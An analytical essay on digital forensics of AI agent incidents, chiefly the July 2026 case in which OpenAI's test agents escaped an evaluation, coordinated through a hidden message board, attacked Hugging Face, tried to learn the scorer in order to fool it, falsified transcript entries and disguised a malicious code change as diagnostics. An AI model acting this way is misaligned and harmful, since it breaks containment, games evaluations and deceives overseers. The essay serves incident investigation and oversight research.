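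To avoid this guesswork, the software would have to save each request exactly as it sent it to the model, after any summarising, trimming and insertion of files. tianpan.co's *Agent Incident Forensics*, a guide for software teams, recommends this, along with saving the exact model version, the sampling settings, the tool descriptions and the agent's software version. Saving every request takes much more space than saving only the new messages, because most of the text repeats from one step to the next. A program can save space by storing each distinct piece of text once and listing, in order, the pieces that made up each request. Even then, the record wouldn't include anything the provider added on its servers.

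### Records that need a link between them

An investigator can also have all the right records but not know which ones belong together. OpenClaw's logs contained lists of the tools available to the model, which help to show what the agent could have done, but there was no record of which session each list belonged to. Gruber and Hilgert matched lists to sessions by time, since a list usually appears just after a run starts. This works if only one run started around then, but the match would be a guess if two started within the same second.

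In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how easily such guesses can be mistaken for findings. They used 64 saved cases from AgentDojo, a test environment that includes a simulated bank. The agents had been asked to cite the inputs behind each action with short labels such as `in-3`. Two language models then acted as investigators. For each case, they had to find the earlier records containing a certain value, such as an account number, and say which of them the agent had cited.

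In one version of the test, Yun and colleagues withheld the table that connected the labels to the records. Sonnet, one of the models, still found every earlier record that contained the value. In 28 cases, however, identifying the record the agent had cited required the table, so the right answer was that the evidence was insufficient. Sonnet named a record anyway in 26 of them, and 22 of those answers happened to be correct. Grading only for accuracy would have counted those 22 as successes, even though the evidence Sonnet received didn't support them.

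With the table, both models produced more findings that were supported by the evidence. For OpenClaw, the equivalent would be to write the session's identifier next to each list of tools. Even a correct citation doesn't show that the agent relied on the input it named.

### Coding agents and outside evidence

Coding agents leave many of the same kinds of files as OpenClaw. *Blacklight* (Kramer, 2026) mapped the local files of Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity CLI, and found credentials, settings, conversations, permissions, project details and connections to outside tools. This suggests that Gruber and Hilgert's list of artefacts applies well beyond OpenClaw. Kramer mapped where the files are but did not examine how their contents change when someone repeats a task, so Gruber and Hilgert's finding about variation still needs to be tested on these products.

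Intrinsec, a security company, found that Codex's `history.jsonl` contains only the user's messages, not the model's replies, although its name suggests a complete record. Each entry includes a session identifier that an investigator can use to look for the matching session file. That file may be gone if the investigation starts late. As of 2025, for example, Claude Code deleted its session files after 30 days by default (Willison, 2025).

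The evidence on the machine also covers only one side of the exchange with a hosted model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) argues that an investigator's access should shape the inquiry more than the type of AI system, because access determines which evidence they can reach. The owner of a computer can hand over OpenClaw's files but not the provider's records. Staeves and colleagues point out that the provider's usage and billing logs may be the only evidence available when investigators can't reach the model. These logs could also help check a transcript. If the provider billed for 41 calls during a session and the transcript accounts for 38, the investigator should look for the other three. They might be missing entries, failed attempts that the software retried, or calls from another program using the same key.

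AgentDFIR is a small open-source forensic tool that can read OpenClaw's transcripts. It labels each action by the evidence for it. If the agent only writes that it has paid the rent, the payment is "reported". If the transcript contains the tool call, the payment is "observed". It becomes "corroborated" only when independent evidence from the computer or network confirms it. An "observed" payment may still have failed, so the investigator would also want the bank's record.

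## Hugging Face, July 2026: the victim's reconstruction

A company attacked by someone else's agent usually has only its own logs, not the files that an agent like OpenClaw leaves on its owner's machine. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, also obtained some of the attacking agent's logs and compared them with its own.

The incident began while OpenAI was testing how well an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could attack software. OpenAI had disabled or reduced the models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The tests were based on ExploitGym, an academic benchmark in which agents find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents left their test environment, took over a code-testing sandbox that a customer of the cloud service Modal had put online, and attacked Hugging Face from there between 9 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical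 report on the incident, the agents ran code on 41 of the machines that process Hugging Face's datasets, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with tests of this kind.

### Two accounts and a shared set of credentials

Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, when it still didn't know which model had attacked it. On 27 July it published a much more detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026).

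The two accounts give different impressions of how complete the evidence is. In the disclosure, Hugging Face describes analysing "the full attacker action log", with more than 17,000 events. In the later timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the company counts only the actions "that we were able to recover" and says it had retrieved "some of the agent logs". So Hugging Face seems to have analysed all the records it had, which did not cover everything the agents did.

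Between the two publications, the companies discovered that they were investigating the same attack. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, while investigating suspicious activity on its own systems, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with another company. OpenAI reported the credentials to Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them. Willison (2026) calls this his favourite detail of the story in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

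Besides the matching credentials, Hugging Face had found the hostname of an OpenAI server and the same outside account that the agents had used for storage. Two unrelated attacks are very unlikely to share all three. The credentials alone wouldn't have settled the question, because two attackers can hold the same stolen credentials. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its agents' role the next day.

### From the agent's logs to a timeline

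Hugging Face's responders retrieved agent logs from the Modal sandbox while trying to stop the intrusion. The sandbox was a good place to look because the agents ran commands there and also used it to collect the results of commands they had run inside Hugging Face. It had no direct network connection to Hugging Face's cluster, so the company's own logs would have shown little of what happened in the sandbox.

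The responders then had to decode the data. The agents had split up, compressed and encrypted much of what they moved, so a plain text search missed it. But they had left the key in their logs, and Hugging Face used it to decode most of the payloads. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a plain scan had found only 25% of the secrets that the company recovered. The recovered total excludes any secrets in payloads that Hugging Face couldn't decode.

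Hugging Face used the decoded logs to work out which commands the agents had run. Some of the actions were submissions of code to the sandbox, which ran code that people sent it for testing. The company then looked for traces of the same actions in its own logs from its dataset-processing machines, its API and the containers that ran the processing software.

One action could leave traces in several places because the agents worked inside Hugging Face at a distance. They uploaded a dataset, Hugging Face's software processed it, and the result came back through the company's API or in another dataset that the agents controlled. In simplified form, with invented details, the records of one action might look like this:

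```
Modal sandbox    14:02:05  agent asks for a list of files in folder A
dataset worker   14:02:09  a process lists folder A
platform API     14:02:14  an account downloads a 12-line result
Modal sandbox    14:02:15  agent receives 12 file names
```

Matching such records by time alone would be risky. On 11 July, the busiest day, Hugging Face recovered an average of more than five actions a minute, so if two clocks differed by a minute, an investigator could easily pair the wrong entries. Machine names wouldn't help much either, because the agents worked through many short-lived environments, each with a new random name, according to ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026). Investigators have to match the records by their content, for example when the same folder and the same 12 names appear in each.

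Some of Hugging Face's records produced alerts during the attack. ZenML reports that an AI system combined these alerts into a coherent warning but gave it too low a priority to page the security team.

Finally, Hugging Face grouped 17,613 actions into about 6,280 clusters. Grouping saves an investigator from reading every retry as a new event. But the number of clusters depends on how similar actions must be to be grouped, so it isn't a count of the different ideas the agents tried.

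noze gives the number of actions for each day:

| Day (UTC) | Actions recovered | Share | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July, from 02:28 | 3,779 | 21% | Taking over the outside sandbox and setting up communications |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 6% | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 44% | Entering Hugging Face and moving between its systems |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 22% | Using stolen credentials to reach the internal network and source code |
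| 13 July, until 14:14 | 1,130 | 6% | Copying data out and cleaning up |

The figure for 13 July is low because Hugging Face cut off the agents' access that day. Until the last recorded action, they were working faster than on 10 July, at about 79 actions an hour compared with 47.

The recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, but the agents spent only about two and a half of them inside Hugging Face's systems. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that the company later corrected its wording on this point. OpenAI's separate investigation supports the shorter figure. It found that the first confirmed leak from a Hugging Face production machine occurred at 04:38 on 11 July, 2.4 days before the last recovered action.

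The distinction also affects how well the evidence supports each part of the timeline. The 4,914 actions on 9 and 10 July, 28% of the total, came before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. The company's API may have recorded a few of them, but the agent's logs must be the only evidence for most.

### The public replay page

Hugging Face also published a web page that replays the attack at between half and four times normal speed. A clock starts at 02:28 on 9 July and a counter climbs towards 17,613. A diagram lights up each system as the agent reaches it, and charts show the attack's nine phases and the number of actions each day. Beside them, a "live action stream" shows "representative commands, as observed". Hugging Face has removed working credentials, hostnames and other identifying details from the stream.

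Despite the stream's name, the page plays back commands without running them. It shows the order and pace of the attack well. It isn't much use for checking Hugging Face's conclusions, because viewers see only the commands that the company selected and edited, and can't look for steps it left out.

Any short selection will also make the attack look more efficient than it was. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed and, in Hugging Face's words, "went nowhere". Only 56 actions, or 0.3% of the total, copied data out, according to Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*. If the page showed actions in proportion, a viewer would watch more than 300 others for each one that copied data out.

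Hatagale, who writes for the security company SecureLayer7, suggests that other organisations test their alarms by running the replayed attack past their monitoring software and noting which action first sets off an alert. This is a good idea, but the public page can't support it, because monitoring software reads machine and network logs and the page provides edited commands. Elastic, another security company, has matched the published stages of the attack to its existing detection rules. This shows which rules should fire, but confirming that they do would require a test on realistic logs.

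Hugging Face could go beyond playback for its own half of the incident by feeding one of the malicious datasets to the repaired processing software, in an isolated copy of the system, and checking that the software rejects it. This would work like one of Chronicle's cut-point replays. The company couldn't re-run the attacker's half this way because it had neither the research model nor the context the model had received at each step.

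### GLM 5.2 as the analyst

Reconstructing more than 17,000 actions by hand was impractical, so Hugging Face gave most of the work to language models. It began with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests. These contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. noze, ZenML and Hatagale all identify the commercial models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

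Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It used a quantised version, which needs less memory because it stores the model's numbers less precisely. Because the model ran on Hugging Face's own machines, the company also avoided sending a provider the many working credentials in the logs.

Hugging Face used GLM to build the timeline, work out which credentials the agents had touched, and list indicators of compromise (addresses, file names and other details that can reveal the same attacker elsewhere). GLM also separated real damage from decoy activity, recovered the encoding scheme and its key, and helped build an interface for browsing the logs. The company estimates that the analysis took hours instead of days.

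The disclosure doesn't mention any check on GLM's output. Hugging Face had brought in outside forensic specialists but doesn't say whether they repeated any of the model's work. After the longer timeline came out, noze still listed independent forensic confirmation as missing.

This matters much less for some of GLM's tasks than for others. Decoding errors are usually easy to spot, because a wrong key produces gibberish, and Hugging Face can compare a decoded access token with the tokens it has issued. Someone can also check a timeline entry against the original log. Separating real damage from decoys is more worrying, because if GLM dismissed a theft as a decoy, there would be no obvious sign of the mistake, and the company might never look at that action again.

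Even a low error rate could be serious. If GLM mislabelled 1% of the 17,613 actions, it would make 176 mistakes, about three times the 56 actions that copied data out. Checking a random sample wouldn't help much, because 300 actions would include, on average, only one of those 56. A better check would have people read every action that GLM linked to stolen data or credentials, then sample the actions it dismissed, concentrating on those that touched sensitive systems.

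Some of the company's most reassuring conclusions rest on other evidence. The agents had obtained permission to change Hugging Face's source code, so they might have tampered with software that other people download. Hugging Face compared its published packages and container images with their expected digests, and noze reports that they matched, a result that doesn't depend on how GLM read the logs. The company also used network traffic records to rule out a bulk download of one internal database.

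### Where two records agree and where they don't

The agents' logs and Hugging Face's logs have different weaknesses. The agents had full control of the Modal sandbox, so they could have altered the logs there. Those logs also record only what came back to the agents, which might not be everything that happened on Hugging Face's machines. The company's logs record what its machines did, but may not be enough to tell an attack from ordinary work. The agents gained administrator access to some of these systems too, so an investigator can't assume every log on them is reliable.

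An action that appears in both records is much harder to dismiss. To fake the folder listing in the earlier example, an intruder would have to write matching entries in the sandbox and in two of Hugging Face's systems. The match also links a process on a dataset worker to a request from the attacker, which neither record could do alone. But the published total of 17,613 actions includes some that don't appear in both records.

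The total is also probably too low. OpenAI describes an agent that used a stolen credential to query Hugging Face through other public web services, apparently without passing through the Modal sandbox. The sandbox's logs wouldn't contain that request, but Hugging Face's API logs might. Months later, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reported many previously unknown behaviours, found from public evidence alone.

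OpenAI's report can also be used to check individual times. Hugging Face's first recovered command with full control of the Modal sandbox dates from 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI dates its first confirmed case to 11:34, seven and a half hours later. Both tables use UTC, so time zones shouldn't explain the gap. The earlier time is plausible, because OpenAI also found that agents had shared instructions at 03:32 for attacking that sandbox. Most likely, each company dated the earliest case it could find in its own records, so a newly found log could move either time earlier.

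According to noze's summary, Hugging Face's review of its source code found no unauthorised commits or branches (saved changes and separate working copies of the code). OpenAI reports that the agents modified a private repository and proposed a change, but that the branch was later deleted and the change was not adopted. These accounts can both be true if the review describes only what remained afterwards. The review is enough to tell whether the agents altered the company's products, but reconstructing what they did also requires the deleted branch.

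### The agent's aim

Hugging Face is more cautious about why the agents attacked it. In the passage Schneier quotes, it writes that "as far as we were able to infer," the agent had concluded that Hugging Face might host the benchmark's models, datasets and reference solutions. It believes the intrusion was "an attempt to cheat the evaluation" by stealing the solutions.

The caution is justified, because the logs came from a machine where the agents ran commands, while the models that chose those commands ran at OpenAI. A command can show that an agent searched for a dataset and downloaded it. But the commands could look identical whether the agent did this to copy the answers, to learn how the test was scored, or to find out what kind of test it was taking.

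Hugging Face also seems to have softened its description of the datasets. In the version that skybrian reproduces in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company stated that the five datasets contained solutions to ExploitGym and an earlier benchmark, CyberGym. In Schneier's copy, from 3 August, it stated only that the datasets' names and files "suggest a connection" to the challenges and solutions. Schneier's version is probably the later one, because Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, quoted other wording from skybrian's version on 28 July. If so, Hugging Face withdrew a firm statement about what the agents had obtained, which had been some of the best evidence for its explanation of the motive.

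Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who could read the models' reasoning, came to a somewhat different view in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 700 agents had taken part and seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

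## The same attack read from OpenAI's transcripts

Hugging Face had to infer the attackers' aim from their commands. OpenAI also had the agents' transcripts, including what the models wrote before each action. In late July 2026, it let three outsiders read them: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research. They published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report.

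### Three visits and a growing set of records

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They started with about 80 transcripts and a partial copy of the message board the agents had used to communicate. By the end of the first visit, OpenAI had added about 200 transcripts and the full copy of the board. It had picked these transcripts by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion, which would favour agents whose part in the attack was already known. For the third visit, in mid-August, OpenAI searched the ExploitGym runs from 7 to 13 July for any mention of the board. This produced 1,196 transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300.

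The agents had made the board out of a shared store for software packages. The copy held about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million began with "zz", the prefix the agents used for their messages. Almost 90% of those were fragments of files, because the agents had to cut each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. After reassembling the fragments, the investigators had about 6,000 files and 63,000 ordinary messages. With an OpenAI researcher's help, they also examined the other 18.8 million entries and found nothing that looked like deliberate communication.

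Most messages were strings of abbreviations that meant little on their own, so the investigators traced messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them. A language model listed the five most important messages written and the ten most important messages read in each section of a transcript, and the investigators matched the two lists. They could then see from the surrounding reasoning what the writer wanted and whether another agent acted on the message. For example, they first thought "PHASEONE" referred to a phase of a joint project, but learned from the larger set of transcripts that it was the name of an agent, and usually meant one that had assigned work to hundreds of others.

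The matching is imprecise. It produced about 110,000 apparent messages, probably in part because it included failed attempts to post. And an agent that changed course after reading a message may have had another reason to do so.

### How much was missing

To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators randomly sampled 100 ordinary messages from the board and had an AI agent search for the author of each. The agent found the exact action that had posted 93 of them. For six more, it found the responsible agent but not the action. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts capture a bit over 90% of it.

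Some of the missing actions came after a transcript had been cut short. Three messages appeared between 30 minutes and three and a half hours after their authors' transcripts ended. Two other messages came from an agent whose environment had reset to an earlier state. The reset erased the latest part of the transcript and of the agent's memory but left its messages on the board, and the agent later reasoned about messages it didn't remember sending. Resets caused the loss of 3% to 4% of activity in total, according to a separate estimate.

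With a sample of 100, the 95% Wilson interval runs from about 95% to almost 100% for messages with a known author, and from 86% to 97% for messages with a known action. So "well over 95%" is likely, but the sample alone doesn't quite establish it. The test also measures only activity on the board, so an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board would be missing from the transcripts without lowering the score. Some agents also exchanged files through other services, though the investigators think this was a small minority of the communication.

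Even a rough test of completeness was very useful. On the second visit, when the investigators had about 285 transcripts, they identified the writers of only 3 of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the activity. It then invited the investigators back for a third visit with a larger set, and they found that agents had falsified parts of the record, which their first search for deception had missed.

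### Restoring the clock

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it couldn't reconstruct the missing times in the time available. So the investigators looked for places where a transcript showed the time, such as when a command printed the date or a web server included it in a reply. The agents often got these timestamps through internet access they weren't supposed to have. The investigators then assigned evenly spaced times to the entries between each timestamp and the next.

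Suppose an agent saw the clock at 14:00 and again 40 entries later, at 14:20. Spacing the entries evenly would put the tenth at 14:05. But if the eleventh was a command that ran for 15 minutes and the others took equal time, the tenth happened soon after 14:01, and the estimate is almost four minutes late.

To check the method, the investigators hid one known time and estimated it from those around it. Across about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and the hidden one was usually close to others. The worst estimate was about nine hours off. The investigators therefore asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. Ten of the investigators' own times were clock readings, accurate to within seconds, and the other ten were estimates, accurate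 to within a few minutes.

The estimated times are accurate enough to chart the attack hour by hour, but not always to establish which agent did something first. At least three agents seem to have falsified a tool call before the agent that popularised the idea, though Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that the times may be wrong. It would also be hard to use the estimates to match single actions with Hugging Face's logs, because the actions came so close together.

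### From one agent to about 700

Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that Hugging Face's first disclosure referred to the attacker in the singular, as an autonomous AI agent. The transcripts show that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the attackers ran on OpenAI's internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had meant all of them to work alone.

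Hugging Face would have had trouble counting the agents, because they shared stolen credentials and worked through the same Modal sandbox. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the board. Early the next morning it also found a way to read files from a Hugging Face server, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. That afternoon a different agent ran code on the company's servers. Someone with only Hugging Face's logs could easily mistake this for one attacker making steady progress.

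The transcripts also help explain why the attack slowed down. Hugging Face recovered only about half as many actions for 12 July as for 11 July. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents' runs stopped at once, and all eleven main coordinators of the attack had stopped by early that morning. The investigators suspect some outside process ended the runs, but they don't know what it was. Without the transcripts, an analyst at Hugging Face might reasonably have thought the attacker was losing interest or had run into a defence.

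The biggest change concerned the agents' aim. In each ExploitGym task, an agent must use a particular software flaw to capture a "flag", secret data that proves it succeeded. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't allow such an attack. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks, so they had little need to steal them.

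The agents had come to believe from the benchmark's paper that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the benchmark had no such check, and Wijk and colleagues understand that the agents could have passed simply by submitting the flags they had calculated. The agents' mistaken belief about scoring helped cause the attack, and the commands in Hugging Face's logs could hardly have revealed that belief.

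### Written reasoning as evidence of motive

The claim that the agents were mainly interested in the scorer rests largely on labels assigned by a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked, and labelled the reasons they gave. An agent could receive several labels.

| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
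|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had been told to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the model had to choose one main reason for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% of them and solutions or other agents' runs for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail. The split supports their conclusion, but most agents were interested in both.

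In July, Willison (2026) described the attack as an attempt to cheat "by stealing the answers". OpenAI still gave much the same explanation in August, writing that the agents were looking for solutions online. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complains that the company's report contains almost none of the models' own words, so readers can't see what its interpretation is based on.

There are grounds for taking these agents' reasoning seriously, though stated reasons can be misleading. Many of the agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One acknowledged this and continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agents also wanted to change the record of their actions to fool the scorer, but a search of all the transcripts found no sign that they tried to do the same with their reasoning. The investigators aren't sure why. One suggestion is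 that OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their reasoning, so these agents may never have learned to worry about a scorer reading it. In that case, they had less reason to make it misleading.

In some cases, an agent's reasoning also fits what it did next. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It worried that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system) and asked the other agents for their views. One vetoed the idea, and the first agent seems to have dropped it. Another agent hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the software it had been told to attack. It sent others to look, and seemed to lose interest when they found no connection. That apparent loss of interest would be good evidence of its motive, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget.

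The searches found very little reasoning about hiding from people, but it is harder to draw conclusions from what the agents didn't write. One agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and labelled it as temporary diagnostics. That label could mislead a human reviewer even if the agent never wrote down a plan to deceive anyone.

A counterfactual replay would be a better test of motive. An investigator could restore an agent to the moment before it joined the attack, tell it that the scorer checks only the flag, and see how often it still joins. If the agents joined mainly out of interest in the scorer, they should join far less often in the replays.

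Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt couldn't run this test on the internal model because OpenAI had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access" (*Hugging Face model evaluation security incident*, 2026). They did have GPT-5.6 Sol, but a test on Sol would apply directly to only about 5% of the attackers. So the written reasons fit much of the agents' behaviour, but nobody has shown that the agents would have behaved differently without them.

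### Falsified entries

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain tool calls that the agents had falsified. All the examples the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. In one, a command returned a word that it couldn't have produced, and the agent then noted in its reasoning that the test had worked. Whenever the agents gave a reason for tampering, it was to fool the automated scorer rather than people, but a false entry can still mislead a human investigator.

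The real number is probably higher, because the search missed some cases, including one by the agent that founded the board. It could also have missed subtler falsification. Wijk and colleagues argue that these crude tests are far from tampering that leaves no evidence, and that they would expect to have seen something in between. That is a fair point, but they were relying on the same imperfect searches to find such intermediate cases. They also found no agent that had managed to rewrite earlier entries in its transcript.

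OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with the falsified results in the transcripts it gave the investigators. The two could be consistent if the graders and monitors use a separate record, but neither report explains the discrepancy.

The message board is a second source of evidence, but any agent could post there under any name, and on 13 July one admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. At least 19 agents then published keys for digital signatures, which let others check who had written a message, but they signed only 429 messages by the end of that day. For most messages, the investigators therefore had to confirm the author by finding the action that had posted the message.

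Someone could also have altered the board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because agents had gained administrator access to the system behind it by 19 July. The investigators saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never succeed, and they think major changes are unlikely. However, they had no transcripts from 19 July.

Hugging Face's own logs could help check the falsified transcripts, because an agent's changes to its transcript would not affect those logs. The investigators instead took some technical details of the intrusion from the two companies' timelines, so their account isn't a fully independent check on those timelines.

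### GPT-5.6 Sol as the reader

Three people couldn't read 1,300 transcripts in six days, especially since many contained millions of tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. The investigators ran twelve searches of the full set, each for a different kind of behaviour. Sol went through every transcript section by section, picked out relevant entries and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another instance of Sol then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, and wrote a report. These and other analyses came to well over a thousand pages. The investigators spot-checked what they could but had no time to read much of the output from some searches.

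Sol made serious mistakes. One instance left out a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In its account of the malicious code change labelled as diagnostics, it did not make clear that the agent had been deceptive. When the investigators asked a second instance to review the case, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because other agents had approved the change.

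Wijk and colleagues can't rule out deliberate deception by Sol. Other instances of the same model had joined the attack, even though they knew it was outside their task. Reading about agents that helped each other might also have made Sol more inclined to do the same. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

One commenter on the report's LessWrong forum page, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, called the method "laughably unacceptable" for a case in which models really were scheming together. Others asked whether the investigators could have used Claude or an open-weight model instead. Hugging Face had used GLM 5.2, which had no part in the attack. A model from another developer would also make mistakes, but it would probably be less likely to share Sol's biases.

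Some findings depend on Sol much more than others do. OpenAI found most of the transcripts with a simple text search, and a person can check a traced message by comparing the board with the author's transcript. But the estimate of 700 attackers relies on Sol's judgment of which agents took part, and the motive counts rely on its interpretation of their reasoning. A sympathetic reader could easily distort those counts. Having people read even 30 of the 100 cases without seeing Sol's labels would have helped.

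### Terms of access and independence

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, their attempts at concealment, their collaboration and the influence of the benchmark. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from its last week. The terms excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May, the further break-ins to OpenAI's systems after 13 July, and OpenAI's safeguards and response to the incident.

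The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's call in July for companies to log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth. METR's proposal included investigating whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern and how it arose in training, but the agreement with OpenAI left out both questions.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It removed some details of how the internal model was trained and used, and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. The private version had more than 100, so the investigators had to paraphrase some of the rest. In return, they could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important that they hadn't been able to describe. They state that it hadn't, but readers can't check this.

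Another LessWrong commenter argues that the report can't be called independent at all, because OpenAI could edit it and could refuse future access or free credits if it disliked the result. The commenter praises the investigators' work and blames OpenAI for the terms. The commenter wants outside investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States, and wants the law to require this after serious incidents if companies won't agree to it.

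Wijk and colleagues concede part of this. They knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and they write that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. But they stand by their conclusions. They point out that they took no payment apart from the credits, and that OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and collected new data at their request. They think the exercise sets "an excellent precedent".

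The terms didn't prevent unwelcome findings, since the extra access led to the discovery of the falsified entries. The restrictions on scope seem more damaging, because they kept the investigators away from OpenAI's own conduct. For example, OpenAI discloses that its staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym evaluation on 27 June, and that the on-call team advised there was no need to stop it. An independent investigator would want to know why, but that question was outside the agreement.

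### Questions about training

OpenAI concludes that its product safeguards would have flagged the incident. It tested this afterwards by evaluating its safety filters on ExploitGym outputs. In what it calls preliminary experiments, it also had a model that reviews risky tool calls check recorded runs from the attack, and that model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

OpenAI could also compare the agents that used the board with those that didn't. The investigators had transcripts almost entirely from agents that had found the board, so they could learn little about why most of the tens of thousands launched that week did not. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI allowed them to reason for longer. Unsolved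 tasks and longer reasoning therefore seem to have contributed to the use of the board.

OpenAI had to look at the internal model's training to learn how it came to behave this way. In one of the training runs that contributed to the model, agents increasingly probed systems they weren't supposed to use, and serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Some of this behaviour was rewarded. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it got access to the original and copied it. The training system rewarded the result, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI also believes that teaching agents to collaborate through an official tool encouraged them to improvise when they didn't have one.

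These explanations are plausible, but a behaviour can become more common during training for several reasons. To find out which apply here, OpenAI would have to train comparable models without the suspect rewards or the collaboration tool and see whether they behaved differently. The July transcripts can't show which rewards taught the model to look for ways around a task, or whether it would have joined the other agents without its training in collaboration. They also can't show why the agents tried to hide their actions from the scorer but didn't hide their reasoning.

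## The same attack rebuilt from public links

*Swarm traces*, published by Alex Forman and seven others on 25 September 2026, rebuilt more than 80,000 of the agents' payloads from links that anyone on the internet could have opened. A payload here is a script or a piece of data that an agent packed up to deliver somewhere else. The group had neither Hugging Face's own logs of the July attack nor the permission OpenAI gave three other outsiders to read its transcripts. The payloads add a lot of public detail about what the agents prepared to do, but they are weaker evidence of what the agents did.

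### A search for different agents

The discovery was partly luck. On 11 September, Forman, Mishka Kharlov and Will Tom learned that internal OpenAI agents had tried to use their startup's product, Parse, in June. The agents belonged to a swarm (a large group of agents acting together) that had become public a week earlier, when collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* reported about 18,000 posts by agents on a small, volunteer-run German wiki. The agents used the wiki to share answers to web-research tasks. According to collusion.wiki, this was probably not the swarm that attacked Hugging Face.

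Forman, Kharlov and Tom looked for signs of the wiki agents in URL scanners, services that open a web address on request and record what they find. One record covered a dozen links from a public link shortener. Each link led to a page with a fragment of encoded text and the identifier of another link. The fragments, once joined and decoded, formed a Python script for scanning Hugging Face's internal network. Another chain of links mentioned OpenAI's internal copy of Artifactory, the package store in which the attacking agents had built their message board.

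Details like these are much better evidence of origin than an agent's own account of who made it. *We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky et al., 2026) describes agents on Tencent's cloud platform that sometimes called themselves Claude, and concludes that they were probably mistaken. A prankster could easily have copied a model's name into a link, but would have struggled to invent accurate details of two companies' private systems.

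### Following the chains

The team then collected the shortener's links from the period of the attack, scanning millions of addresses to do so, and wrote programs to follow each link to the next. An invented and harmless chain shows what the programs had to do:

| Link | Fragment on its page | Decoded fragment | Next link |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | `cHJpbnQo` | `print(` | B |
| B | `J2hlbGxv` | `'hello` | C |
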